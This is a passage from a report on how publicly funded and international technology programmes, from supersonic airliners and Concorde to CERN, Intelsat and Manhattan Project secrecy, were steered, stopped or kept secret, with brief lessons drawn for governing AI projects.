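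President Richard Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969. Government officials concluded in one that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable. Outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended in the other that the contracts be ended. Nixon kept Garwin's report secret and went ahead, saying that he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport. Primack and von Hippel (1974) point out in *The Supersonic Transport* that all three of Kennedy's dangers had occurred by then. The programme had included opportunities to cancel from the start, but the people responsible for using them wanted the aircraft.

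### How Congress came to refuse

William Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory in Massachusetts, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967. He ran it on evenings and weekends, and addressed newsletters to its 4,000 members with a homemade machine. Newspapers reprinted his maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes.

Publicity alone did not change votes. In 1969 Representative Henry Reuss forced the release of the officials' review, but Congress still approved the money by its usual large margin. Boeing's home-state senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, sat on committees that controlled billions of dollars of other spending, so their colleagues had good reason to oblige them.

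The hearings of 1970 gave the critics a national audience. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that water vapour from 500 supersonic aircraft might damage the ozone layer. Scientists later worried more about the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust than the water. Garwin told Congress that one supersonic airliner would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The expected level was 125 decibels, and the limit for new subsonic jets was 108. Every 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, so a gap of 17 means about 50 times.

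The economic case against the project was just as damaging. Fifteen prominent economists opposed it, including Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, who rarely agreed. The Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their states could expect. George Eads, a young economist at Princeton, responded with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they would get back.

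The aircraft became an issue in that autumn's elections. The Senate voted against funding it in December, and the House did the same in March 1971, by 215 to 204. The Senate confirmed the decision a week later by 51 to 46, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*, although Nixon had telephoned a wavering senator to plead for his vote. In May the Senate rejected an attempt to revive the programme, then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in it, as The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported. Boeing had already laid off 7,500 workers.

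Primack and von Hippel conclude that noise and pollution drew attention to the project, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money.

### The treaty without an exit

British ministers had doubts about Concorde before they approved it. A cabinet committee under R. A. Butler reported that it could not be justified on normal economic grounds, and the manufacturers wanted public money to cover almost all the development costs. The treaty with France has seven short articles, which divide the work, spending and sales proceeds equally but give neither country a way to leave.

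The lack of a cancellation clause was deliberate. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) includes a discussion among former ministers, officials and engineers. One official had asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, about the missing clause. Thorneycroft replied that nobody could start such a large project with the French on the assumption that it would stop. A Foreign Office lawyer had heard another reason, that the French usually backed out.

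The treaty ended up keeping Britain in the project. In October 1964 a new Labour government, facing an economic crisis, announced that it wanted to re-examine Concorde, which it meant to cancel. Its law officers warned that France could sue in the International Court and might win about £200 million, more than the original estimate for developing the aircraft. The government backed down in January 1965. Within three months it had cancelled three military aircraft it was developing alone, including the TSR-2 bomber, which had already flown. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, thought that cancelling all four in six months would have been too much for the industry, so the military cancellations may also have helped Concorde survive.

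In January 1968 ministers expected cancelling Concorde to save about £200 million, but to cost up to £200 million in damages and another £50 million in payments to British firms. They decided to wait until 1969, when a lack of firm orders might give them legal grounds to withdraw, although they expected to spend another £100 million in the meantime. By March 1969 the attorney general put the risk of "unacceptable costs" at fifty-fifty. But 16,000 people were now working on Concorde, half of them in Bristol, where the responsible minister, Tony Benn, was an MP (History of Government's *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019)).

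The legal danger may have been smaller than it looked. M. J. Michell, who worked on Concorde at the trade department, later gathered that French government lawyers had expected to lose. Jenkins came to believe that France would have agreed to a "quiet funeral" in 1964 if Britain had raised the matter privately instead of announcing it.

Concorde's cost kept climbing, partly because its payload was only about 6% of its take-off weight. When the aircraft grew heavier, it needed a bigger wheel, which no longer fitted in the wing. Engineers covered the wheel with a bulge, which increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a stronger structure to carry the fuel, and then an even bigger wheel. In 1967 Peter Champion, who worked for the British manufacturer, forecast the final weight to within about 1%, but his managing director told him to tear the paper up.

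By early 1974 British and French officials had agreed that Concorde was not commercially viable, which gave Britain the legal grounds to cancel that it had lacked. Prime Minister Harold Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing then took about 15 minutes to agree to finish the 16 aircraft in production and build no more. Only the two countries' national airlines bought any. The public cost had risen from an estimate of up to £170 million to over £1.7 billion, of which British taxpayers paid about £880 million.

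When Congress voted to stop funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, two Concorde prototypes had been flying for two years. Boeing had not finished one, which made the American aircraft easier to drop. But Britain had already tried and failed to leave the Concorde project in 1964, when the aircraft existed only on paper and Collingridge would have expected it to be easy to steer. At that stage, Britain's treaty with France was a greater obstacle to leaving than the hardware.

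Britain and the United States also controlled the money differently. The British cabinet reviewed Concorde every few months, but each time it had to weigh the treaty, relations with Europe and jobs in Bristol. Parliament asked many questions and its committees issued critical reports, to little effect. Congress could refuse a president's funding request outright, and no treaty bound it to continue.

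Campaigners did limit where Concorde could fly. The FAA banned civil aircraft from making sonic booms over American land, and New York's airport authority kept Concorde out until the airlines won in court. Flights to New York began in November 1977.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946 the US military began work on a bomber that could stay in the air for days because its jet engines would heat air with a reactor instead of by burning fuel. The reactor needed heavy shielding to protect the crew. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* put the cost at about $1.04 billion by the time the programme ended in March 1961. Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but had not built a prototype of the bomber or flown any aircraft on nuclear power.

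In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme's planned test flights, but the research continued. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a nuclear aircraft had considerable potential, but that they could not state a military requirement for one. The next month the Pentagon's research director reported that an aircraft that could "just barely fly" was at least four years away. The congressional committee on atomic energy still wanted an early flight, partly to raise the world's confidence in American science.

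Kennedy ended the nuclear-powered aircraft programme two months after taking office, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was a very remote possibility. By then, long-range missiles were taking over much of the bomber's role. General Electric, which built one of the two engine systems, also blamed the lack of a military requirement, according to a University of Wisconsin student paper. Safety affected the plans but did not decide the outcome. In December 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which was paying for half the work, refused to let the aircraft fly from its reactor testing site in Idaho.

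### Digging with nuclear explosions

Project Plowshare was the AEC's attempt to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosives, such as digging harbours and canals or breaking up rock to release natural gas. It included 27 nuclear tests between 1957 and 1973, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. A commonly quoted figure for its total cost is $770 million.

Excavation was the first part to fail. An explosion that throws out a crater also throws out radioactive debris, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited any explosion whose debris crossed a national border. In December 1968 a test called Schooner released radioactivity beyond the test site, and the government approved no more crater tests, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*. An explosion in New Mexico in 1967 raised gas production six to eight times, but the gas was slightly radioactive.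 *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* concludes that the method worked technically but its economics remained uncertain. In 1974 Colorado, where the AEC had set off two of the gas explosions, amended its constitution to require a statewide vote before any more nuclear explosions.

The government closed Plowshare in 1977. In a review of Kaufman's *Project Plowshare*, the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin calls the test ban the main obstacle, but also lists cost overruns and a collapse of public confidence in the AEC. Plowshare is the only one of these programmes in which harm to the public was a major reason for the end. Even so, the AEC kept setting off nuclear explosions to release natural gas until 1973, more than four years after the last crater test.

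### How private investors stop

Private projects usually end when somebody refuses to provide more money. Airlines had reserved 74 Concordes by 1967, but the reservations cost them little, and Pan American and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973. In 2001 Boeing proposed an airliner that would fly just below the speed of sound, but abandoned it the next year because airlines preferred cheaper flights to faster ones. Aerion, which was designing a supersonic business jet, closed for lack of money in 2021 despite reported orders worth more than $11 billion. These decisions were made for financial reasons, and none required hearings, a vote or consultation with people under the flight path.

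Boom, an American company, is the most prominent of those trying to revive supersonic airliners. Its small test aircraft, XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025. Flying only slightly faster than sound at high altitude can keep the sonic boom from reaching the ground, because sound travels faster in the warmer air below and the shock wave bends back upwards. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. But Boom had not built its airliner, Overture, by the start of 2026, and had just begun selling a version of its engine to generate power for data centres, partly to pay for the aircraft. The US Air Force has also given Boom a contract worth up to $60 million.

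The FAA's ban held back private supersonic airliners for half a century, even though the government owned no share in any of them. It also applied to Concorde, which American legislators had no financial power over.

### When refusing money worked

The American supersonic airliner is the best case for the claim that public funding makes a technology easier to stop. But without public money, private investors would probably have ended the project sooner or never begun it. After the Senate vote, NZPA-Reuter reported only a slim chance of finding enough money elsewhere.

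Jobs and prestige protected all of these programmes for years. They can also lead the state to keep open operations it only partly owns. The R Street Institute, which opposes public stakes in AI companies, notes that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to prevent the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Jobs did not save Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, because they were concentrated in one state and Eads had shown most of the others that they would lose money. Congress rescued much of Constellation, whose contractors had support from more states.

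Programmes were also easier to end when no user demanded the result. The armed forces could not say what they needed a nuclear aircraft for, whereas the Joint Chiefs had pressed Truman for the hydrogen bomb. A new president could also make cancellation easier. Kennedy had not staked his reputation on the nuclear aircraft and cancelled it, but Nixon, who had the same opportunity with the supersonic airliner in 1969, continued it. Compensation probably made the airliner's eventual cancellation easier to accept, while Britain kept Concorde going because it feared having to pay compensation.

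None of these programmes was both dangerous and successful. Congress cancelled an aircraft that airlines were unlikely to buy, and Kennedy cancelled one that could not fly.

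## CERN and Intelsat

Britain's Concorde treaty with France had no provision for either country to withdraw. Larger groups of states shared the cost of the CERN laboratory and of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, and the treaties for both let any member leave. Each state has one vote at CERN regardless of how much it pays, while at Intelsat a member's votes depended on its investment.

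### CERN's rules

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to pure research and work closely related to it. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and must publish its results or make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. Members agree to help exchange scientific information, but each may hold back information it thinks would harm its security. Britain had already tested an atomic bomb when it joined, and France tested one in 1960, both through national programmes that the convention did not cover. Members gave up little by making CERN open, because they kept their secret work elsewhere.

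CERN's member states pay in proportion to their national income, on a scale that the governing Council revises every three years. Approving the budget requires two-thirds of the states voting, and approving a new programme requires two-thirds of all members. In 2008, when CERN had 20 members, any seven could have blocked a new accelerator, however little they paid, but the richest could not have blocked one alone. A state that gives notice of withdrawal leaves at the end of the following financial year.

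The United States tried to build a larger collider than CERN's as a national project, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, with a planned tunnel 52 miles around. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law review article, recounts that Congress cancelled it in October 1993 after spending $2 billion. CERN's project survived. Pooling the money made it harder to stop, even though the treaty let members withdraw. No single legislature could end the project, and a government that pulled out would have saved only its own share while the others carried on.

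### The fear of the Large Hadron Collider

That project became the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 kilometres in circumference under the French-Swiss border. It started up in September 2008 and collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth.

CERN's answer to concerns about black holes changed over time. In 1999 physicists reviewing an American collider concluded that no machine in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists calculated that if space had hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make one every second. In 2003 a panel appointed by CERN replied that any such black hole would evaporate at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 but nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had supported Hawking's prediction,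 co-wrote a paper calling that prediction an open question.

In 2007 CERN's management set up a new group of five physicists, who published *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* the next year (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four of them worked in CERN's Theory Division. The report lists the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow, but Johnson found that its first version gave him a CERN affiliation too. CERN never presented the group as independent.

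The group's main argument rested on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. About 250,000 a second arrive with at least the energy of an LHC collision. Over the Earth's 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions, compared with about 10¹⁷ planned for each of the LHC's two main detectors. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced about a hundred thousand times as many such collisions on Earth as the whole LHC programme would.

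This argument has a gap, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so what they create can be slow enough to stay. Electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth in either case, but neutral ones might not. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, had worked on this case with Steven Giddings of the University of California, who had co-written one of the 2001 papers. They calculated that with seven or more dimensions, a trapped black hole would need billions of years to do any harm. With five dimensions, the shortest time was about 300,000 years, which was not reassuring enough.

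They turned to white dwarfs, dead stars dense enough to stop a fast black hole and let it grow quickly. They identified eight surviving white dwarfs whose mass, age and magnetic field meant that cosmic rays would have destroyed them long ago if dangerous black holes were possible. The group also considered strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. It concluded that the LHC was less likely to make them than earlier machines, because its collisions were at least as hot and would break them apart.

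This was a better argument than the one from 2003, because it would hold even if Hawking was wrong. Johnson objects that the review overstated it. Giddings and Mangano had conceded that the Earth's survival could not rule out every case, yet the review's opening pages rely heavily on that survival. The review does explain the gap and the white dwarf argument a few pages later.

### Who checked the checkers

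The president of the Council asked CERN's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. Five of its members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, read the documents and fully endorsed the conclusions. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* adds that the white-dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders.

In a press release, CERN (2008) quoted the Council's president describing the committee as "20 independent experts". These experts had not written the review, but they advised CERN on its science and got their seats from the Council. According to the CERN Council's *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008), the Council extended the terms of two of the five reviewers by six months on the day it received their report. The change was routine, made to put every member on the same calendar, and nothing suggests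 that it influenced them. But a regulator's staff would not normally depend for their posts on the body they were checking.

In 2010 John Ellis, one of the five authors, told *Physics World* that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, takes this as a sign that the research set out to reach a particular result. It could equally mean that Ellis thought the evidence from cosmic rays had long since settled the matter. Johnson's more serious point is that there were hardly any disinterested people to ask, since CERN itself said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. He also argues that when experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that they have made a mistake is far larger than that probability.

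In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because its American builders had overlooked a simple balance of forces, an error that four engineering reviews also missed. In 2008, shortly after the start-up, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units and released six tons of helium into the tunnel. The safety argument based on white dwarfs does not depend on anyone's engineering, so these accidents do not weaken it. The 2007 failure does show that repeated internal review can miss an elementary error.

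No court could order another review of the collider's safety. CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from their courts, and although it must offer some way to settle disputes, it chooses the method. Two opponents sued the US government, which had helped to fund the collider, for not preparing an environmental impact statement. The judge wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but dismissed the case because the American role was too small for the law to apply. Because so many governments funded the collider, each had only partial responsibility for it.

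CERN was much more open about the possible dangers of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) than the Manhattan Project, which secretly calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere. CERN put the technical review online with a plain summary in several languages. This allowed Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist outside CERN, to publish a rebuttal, and Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points before the first collisions. CERN examined the danger in public three times, if its reviewers' work is included, but nobody outside CERN and its member governments had the power to delay the LHC. The collider has since run for years without harm.

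### Votes in proportion to money

Intelsat began as an alternative to a private monopoly. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it wanted to build an international satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), this system would probably have linked rich countries through medium-altitude satellites and expensive ground stations. President John F. Kennedy's administration wanted a network that would reach developing countries before the Soviet Union gained influence there. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company. Telephone and telegraph carriers could own half its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

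Governments then negotiated an interim agreement, which opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gave each participant a quota that set its share of costs, ownership and votes. Comsat, which signed for the United States, had 61%. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Canada 3.75%. Ten of the 19 original participants had less than the 1.5% needed for a seat on the governing committee, so they could sit on it only by pooling quotas.

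Comsat's shareholders supplied the American money in Intelsat, while most of the other participants were governments or state telephone administrations. American taxpayers had paid for much of the underlying technology, including all the rockets.

Comsat had a majority of the votes but could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including those on charges, budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 votes in addition to Comsat's. If members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these needed only 8.5 more votes than Comsat's.

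| Decision | Votes needed | Who could block it in 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Majority of votes cast | Comsat alone |
| Fourteen listed matters | Comsat's 61 plus 12.5 | Comsat alone, or the Western European members together |
| Satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches for the first global system, after 60 days | Comsat's 61 plus 8.5 | Comsat alone, or all the Western Europeans plus Canada, Australia or Japan |

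Western Europe had 30.5 votes in total, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. The Europeans could therefore delay the choice of satellite for 60 days, after which Comsat could go ahead with the votes of the other three countries. Britain, France and West Germany could not block anything alone. On matters outside the 60-day rule, such as charges or Comsat's fee as manager, a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely. The other members could also stop a meeting by staying away, because a quorum required 8.5 votes besides Comsat's.

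Newcomers reduced everyone's quota, but the agreement limited their combined share to 17%, so Comsat's quota could never fall below about 50.6%. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously. The rules probably mattered most as a threat, since Comsat had to offer something to at least a few allies.

The agreement also limited members' costs. They committed to their shares of an estimated $200 million and did not have to contribute beyond that. A special conference had to meet before total contributions could pass $300 million. Concorde's partners had no such limits. Intelsat's members could see the accounts and use inventions from jointly funded contracts without paying royalties, but Intelsat, unlike CERN, did not have to publish its technical results.

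### How the American share fell

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and could reach every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. By then its members were renegotiating who would control it, because the interim agreement had required proposals for a permanent agreement by January 1969.

The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and gave every government one vote in a new assembly. Comsat lost its role as manager, with a transition period until 1979. Members could also set up separate regional networks, after following a procedure meant to protect Intelsat. Few of the other programmes transferred control so smoothly. Intelsat did so without an accident or a budget crisis because everyone had agreed on a date for renegotiating the arrangement before anyone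 knew how well the satellites would work.

American negotiators had expected to lose influence and accepted this in exchange for a quick start. They mainly wanted control over the first big design choice, between medium-altitude satellites and geostationary ones, which stay above one point on the equator and can serve simple ground stations. They got the geostationary system. Their allies gained more votes after that choice had become expensive to reverse, much as Collingridge would have predicted.

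Steering Intelsat had little to do with preventing harm. Its worst accident happened on a launch it had bought. In February 1996, the first flight of a Chinese rocket, carrying an Intelsat satellite, crashed near a village and killed at least six people by the official count. EchoStar, a private American broadcaster, had used another Chinese rocket weeks earlier, so shared public ownership does not seem to have made Intelsat a more cautious customer.

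### Private rivals and privatisation

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. Domestic satellites began to take its business in the 1970s, regional networks in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. PanAmSat, an American company, launched the first privately owned international satellite in 1988. The company could concentrate on profitable routes, while Intelsat could not charge poor countries more than rich ones for the same service. When competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices on busy routes, it had to cut them everywhere.

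The end of the Cold War also removed Washington's main political reason for its interest in Intelsat, and in 2001 the members turned it into a private company. A small intergovernmental body remained to monitor the company's obligations to countries that depended on it. Governments could still license satellites and allocate radio frequencies, as they did for PanAmSat, but they no longer voted on the network's budget or design. Intelsat bought PanAmSat in 2006, filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and became part of the Luxembourg operator SES in 2025.

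Private competition gave customers the option to go elsewhere, which votes had not. It did less for countries with little traffic, which had needed the old pricing rule. The private operators were not noticeably more dangerous, but communications satellites pose so little danger that a difference would be hard to see.

### What the members kept out

Both bodies have become models for proposed AI projects, including the one in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The main objection to these models is that neither body built anything as dangerous or as militarily decisive as a nuclear weapon. CERN's research had no obvious military use, and the one catastrophe that people feared from it was hypothetical. Its most influential invention, the World Wide Web, was a by-product. Tim Berners-Lee devised it there in 1989 to manage information about the planned collider,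 and the member states had no control over how the rest of the world used it.

Forethought replies that Intelsat's satellites were valuable both commercially and strategically. The Pentagon wanted to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages, and thought satellites might keep working after a nuclear strike destroyed ground radio stations. Washington also expected to gain influence over newly independent countries by supplying their telephone and television links. The United States could have built the system alone but chose to share ownership, which is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes give up control of something it values.

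The 1964 agreement limits how far that reply applies. It left rocket development out of the shared costs and gave members no right to use inventions relating to launchers. A rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can also carry a warhead. The armed forces built separate satellites for their secret communications, and American export controls kept Intelsat from learning much about them. When Europe later asked about sharing GPS on similar terms, the United States refused. Sharing worked for the parts of a technology that governments were willing to show their allies. The Baruch Plan, which would have shared the most dangerous part, never got past negotiation.

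## What secrecy cost

CERN could publish its results because its members did their weapons research in separate national programmes, which published almost nothing. That secrecy may be the most serious drawback of publicly funding military technology, since it can shut out the people who are supposed to supervise the spending.

### Secret by default

Physicists began keeping the bomb secret before any government asked them to. In 1939 Leo Szilard urged colleagues abroad to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, but by 1940 American physicists were holding papers back. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI, quotes an Oak Ridge National Laboratory history on the most important of these papers, which showed that graphite would make an excellent reactor moderator. German scientists measured graphite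 wrongly, rejected it, and spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water. The historian Mark Walker gives secrecy less credit, because a German physicist traced the error to impurities and the army decided pure graphite would cost too much.

Secrecy also gave the Soviet Union a clue that the United States was working on a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building one.

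The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. Information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment someone thought of it, unless the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers call this "born secret". Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

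The rule applied no matter who had paid for the work. Mark and Scher note that Restricted Data can originate outside the government, including in academic research. In 1979 the government used the rule against *The Progressive*, a small magazine planning to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article for six months, until a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped its case. No higher court has settled whether the state can classify what a private citizen works out alone. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a ban on publication only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

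### What overseers did not know

As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in military contracts. In June 1943 his staff asked about a huge plant being built at Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave it alone, and he agreed. When Truman tried again the next year, Stimson refused and wrote in his diary that Truman was untrustworthy. Truman had learned that the plant had something to do with a powerful secret weapon, but he knew little more when he became vice president.

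On the evening of 12 April 1945, hours after Roosevelt's death, Stimson told Truman that the country was developing an explosive of enormous power. He and General Leslie Groves gave Truman a full briefing on 25 April, fifteen weeks before Hiroshima. As a senator, Truman had been one of the few people in Congress whose job was to question military spending, and he had been turned away. He then had little time to decide how to use the weapon. Most of Congress knew even less. Stimson and two colleagues told a few House leaders about the project in February 1944, and those leaders got the funding approved without explaining it to other members.

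Secrecy also led Congress to make a mistake in its treatment of Britain. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec to share work on the bomb. Congress had not seen the agreement when it passed the 1946 Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear information. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, reportedly told Churchill later that he would not have proposed it in that form if he had known of the agreement. Britain began its own bomb programme in 1947, although it might have done so even without the Act.

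The fullest account of what officials hid from the public came from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994 after newspaper articles by Eileen Welsome. Its October 1995 report identified about 4,000 experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. In the best known, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the AEC injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to learn how fast the body excretes it, so that they could protect bomb workers. The doctors told almost none of the patients what the injections contained.

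The committee found that officials had kept some of this work secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. In April 1947 an AEC official ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", reasons unrelated to national security. Researchers who examined surviving plutonium patients again in 1973 still did not tell them the truth. The government did not settle with most of the families until 1996.

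Officials also hid deliberate releases of radiation. One night in December 1949, Hanford's operators released around 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, partly to test methods of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The accident at Three Mile Island released less than 30 curies. People living downwind of Hanford did not learn of the 1949 release until 1986.

Secrecy was not the only cause of such abuses. The committee concluded that most of the 4,000 experiments used doses too small to do much harm, and researchers published many of them openly. The US Public Health Service published results from its Tuskegee study in medical journals while leaving Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. But publication gave outsiders a chance to object, and a whistleblower's complaint to the press ended the Tuskegee study in 1972. Most of the plutonium patients died before outsiders had that chance.

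### Mayak and Sverdlovsk

Soviet secrecy went much further. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling failed and the waste dried out. The explosion had the force of at least 70 tons of TNT, and the wind carried about a tenth of the radioactivity across a region where some 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved about 10,000 of them out over the next two years without telling them why, and did not admit the accident until 1989.

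In 1976 the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the 1957 nuclear disaster in the Urals in a British magazine, and the chairman of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had known of an accident there for well over a decade but had not made it public. Critics suspect that it wanted to protect the American nuclear industry, though it may only have been protecting its sources.

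Eleven days after the Mayak explosion, a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, which was also a state-owned military plant. The British government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland, and the public knew why within days. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a summary of the inquiry, partly because he feared that the full version would discourage the Americans from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain again. The full version stayed secret until 1988. Even in a democracy with a free press, the government hid the reasons for the accident, though it did not hide the accident itself as the Soviet state had.

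In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Doctors at first mistook some cases for pneumonia. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so it was also concealing a violation. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible.

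Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the meat story plausible, then led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending up to four kilometres downwind of the laboratory. A weather record and a list of addresses could have shown this in a week, but outside experts could not establish it until thirteen years later, after a change of government.

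Secrecy also hurt the programmes that relied on it. For instance, Soviet reactor operators at Chernobyl did not know about an earlier accident that might have warned them.

### What the spies got

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany, Japan, most of Congress and the future president Harry Truman, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, an American who arrived there aged 18, each gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb without knowing about the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviets only a year or two, because they also had to find uranium and build reactors.

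Secrecy may have left American leaders overconfident. Groves thought the Soviets might need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. The Franck Report, written by Chicago scientists who assumed that physics would not stay secret, estimated three or four.

According to Hatz, Ord uses this to reject the argument that AI developers could leave most of their safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, and do it while they are safely ahead. Ord thinks that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak about as fast as they did in the 1940s, so rivals would stay close behind and developers would have little time for safety work.

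Ord's argument seems sound, but it rests largely on one project and one spying state, which was an ally with committed sympathisers inside the laboratory. The argument is stronger for AI, because a company's researchers can change employers and take what they know with them, which Los Alamos physicists could not easily do in wartime. Hatz also describes an argument by Zaidi and Dafoe that secrecy harms an organisation's own deliberations and the trust needed to cooperate with rivals. In a small example, security officers forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos.

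### The cost to invention

In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross measured how secrecy affects later research. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Each order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from describing the invention or filing abroad. Most orders covered advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government cancelled most of them when the war ended.

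Gross compared these inventions with similar ones that had not received a secrecy order. He used later patents that cited an invention as a sign that others had built on it. The secret inventions led to less and later follow-on work and were less likely to reach the market. Companies that had received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after most of the orders were lifted. Celera's short-lived restrictions on gene data had a similarly lasting effect.

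Gross found that the orders kept the technology out of public view, as the government wanted. His estimates probably cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the war, because officials chose the inventions with the most military value, and demand for those fell in 1945. The estimates also leave out the possible gain from denying radar improvements to Germany, which could easily have been worth the loss. The orders also applied to private inventors whose work the government had not funded. The power to impose them became permanent in 1951, and several thousand are in force today.

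British intelligence discovered public-key encryption in secret several years before academics published it. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the idea in 1970. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ made little use of either, partly because computers were too slow. American academics published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, and companies later used them for internet commerce. GCHQ acknowledged its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

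Secrecy delayed the public's access by only a few years, because outsiders reached the same idea independently. Diffie and Hellman also saw at once that it could be used to sign documents, which the British papers do not seem to have developed. If nobody outside had been working on the problem, the loss would have been much larger and nobody would have known about it.

An American case is more favourable to secrecy. While designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, IBM researchers discovered a powerful attack on such ciphers and strengthened the design against it. The NSA already knew of the attack and asked IBM to keep it quiet. When academics rediscovered it around 1990, they were surprised at how well the standard resisted it. But for nearly two decades outsiders had suspected that the NSA's secret involvement had weakened the cipher, with reason, because the agency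 had also supported a key too short to stay secure for long.

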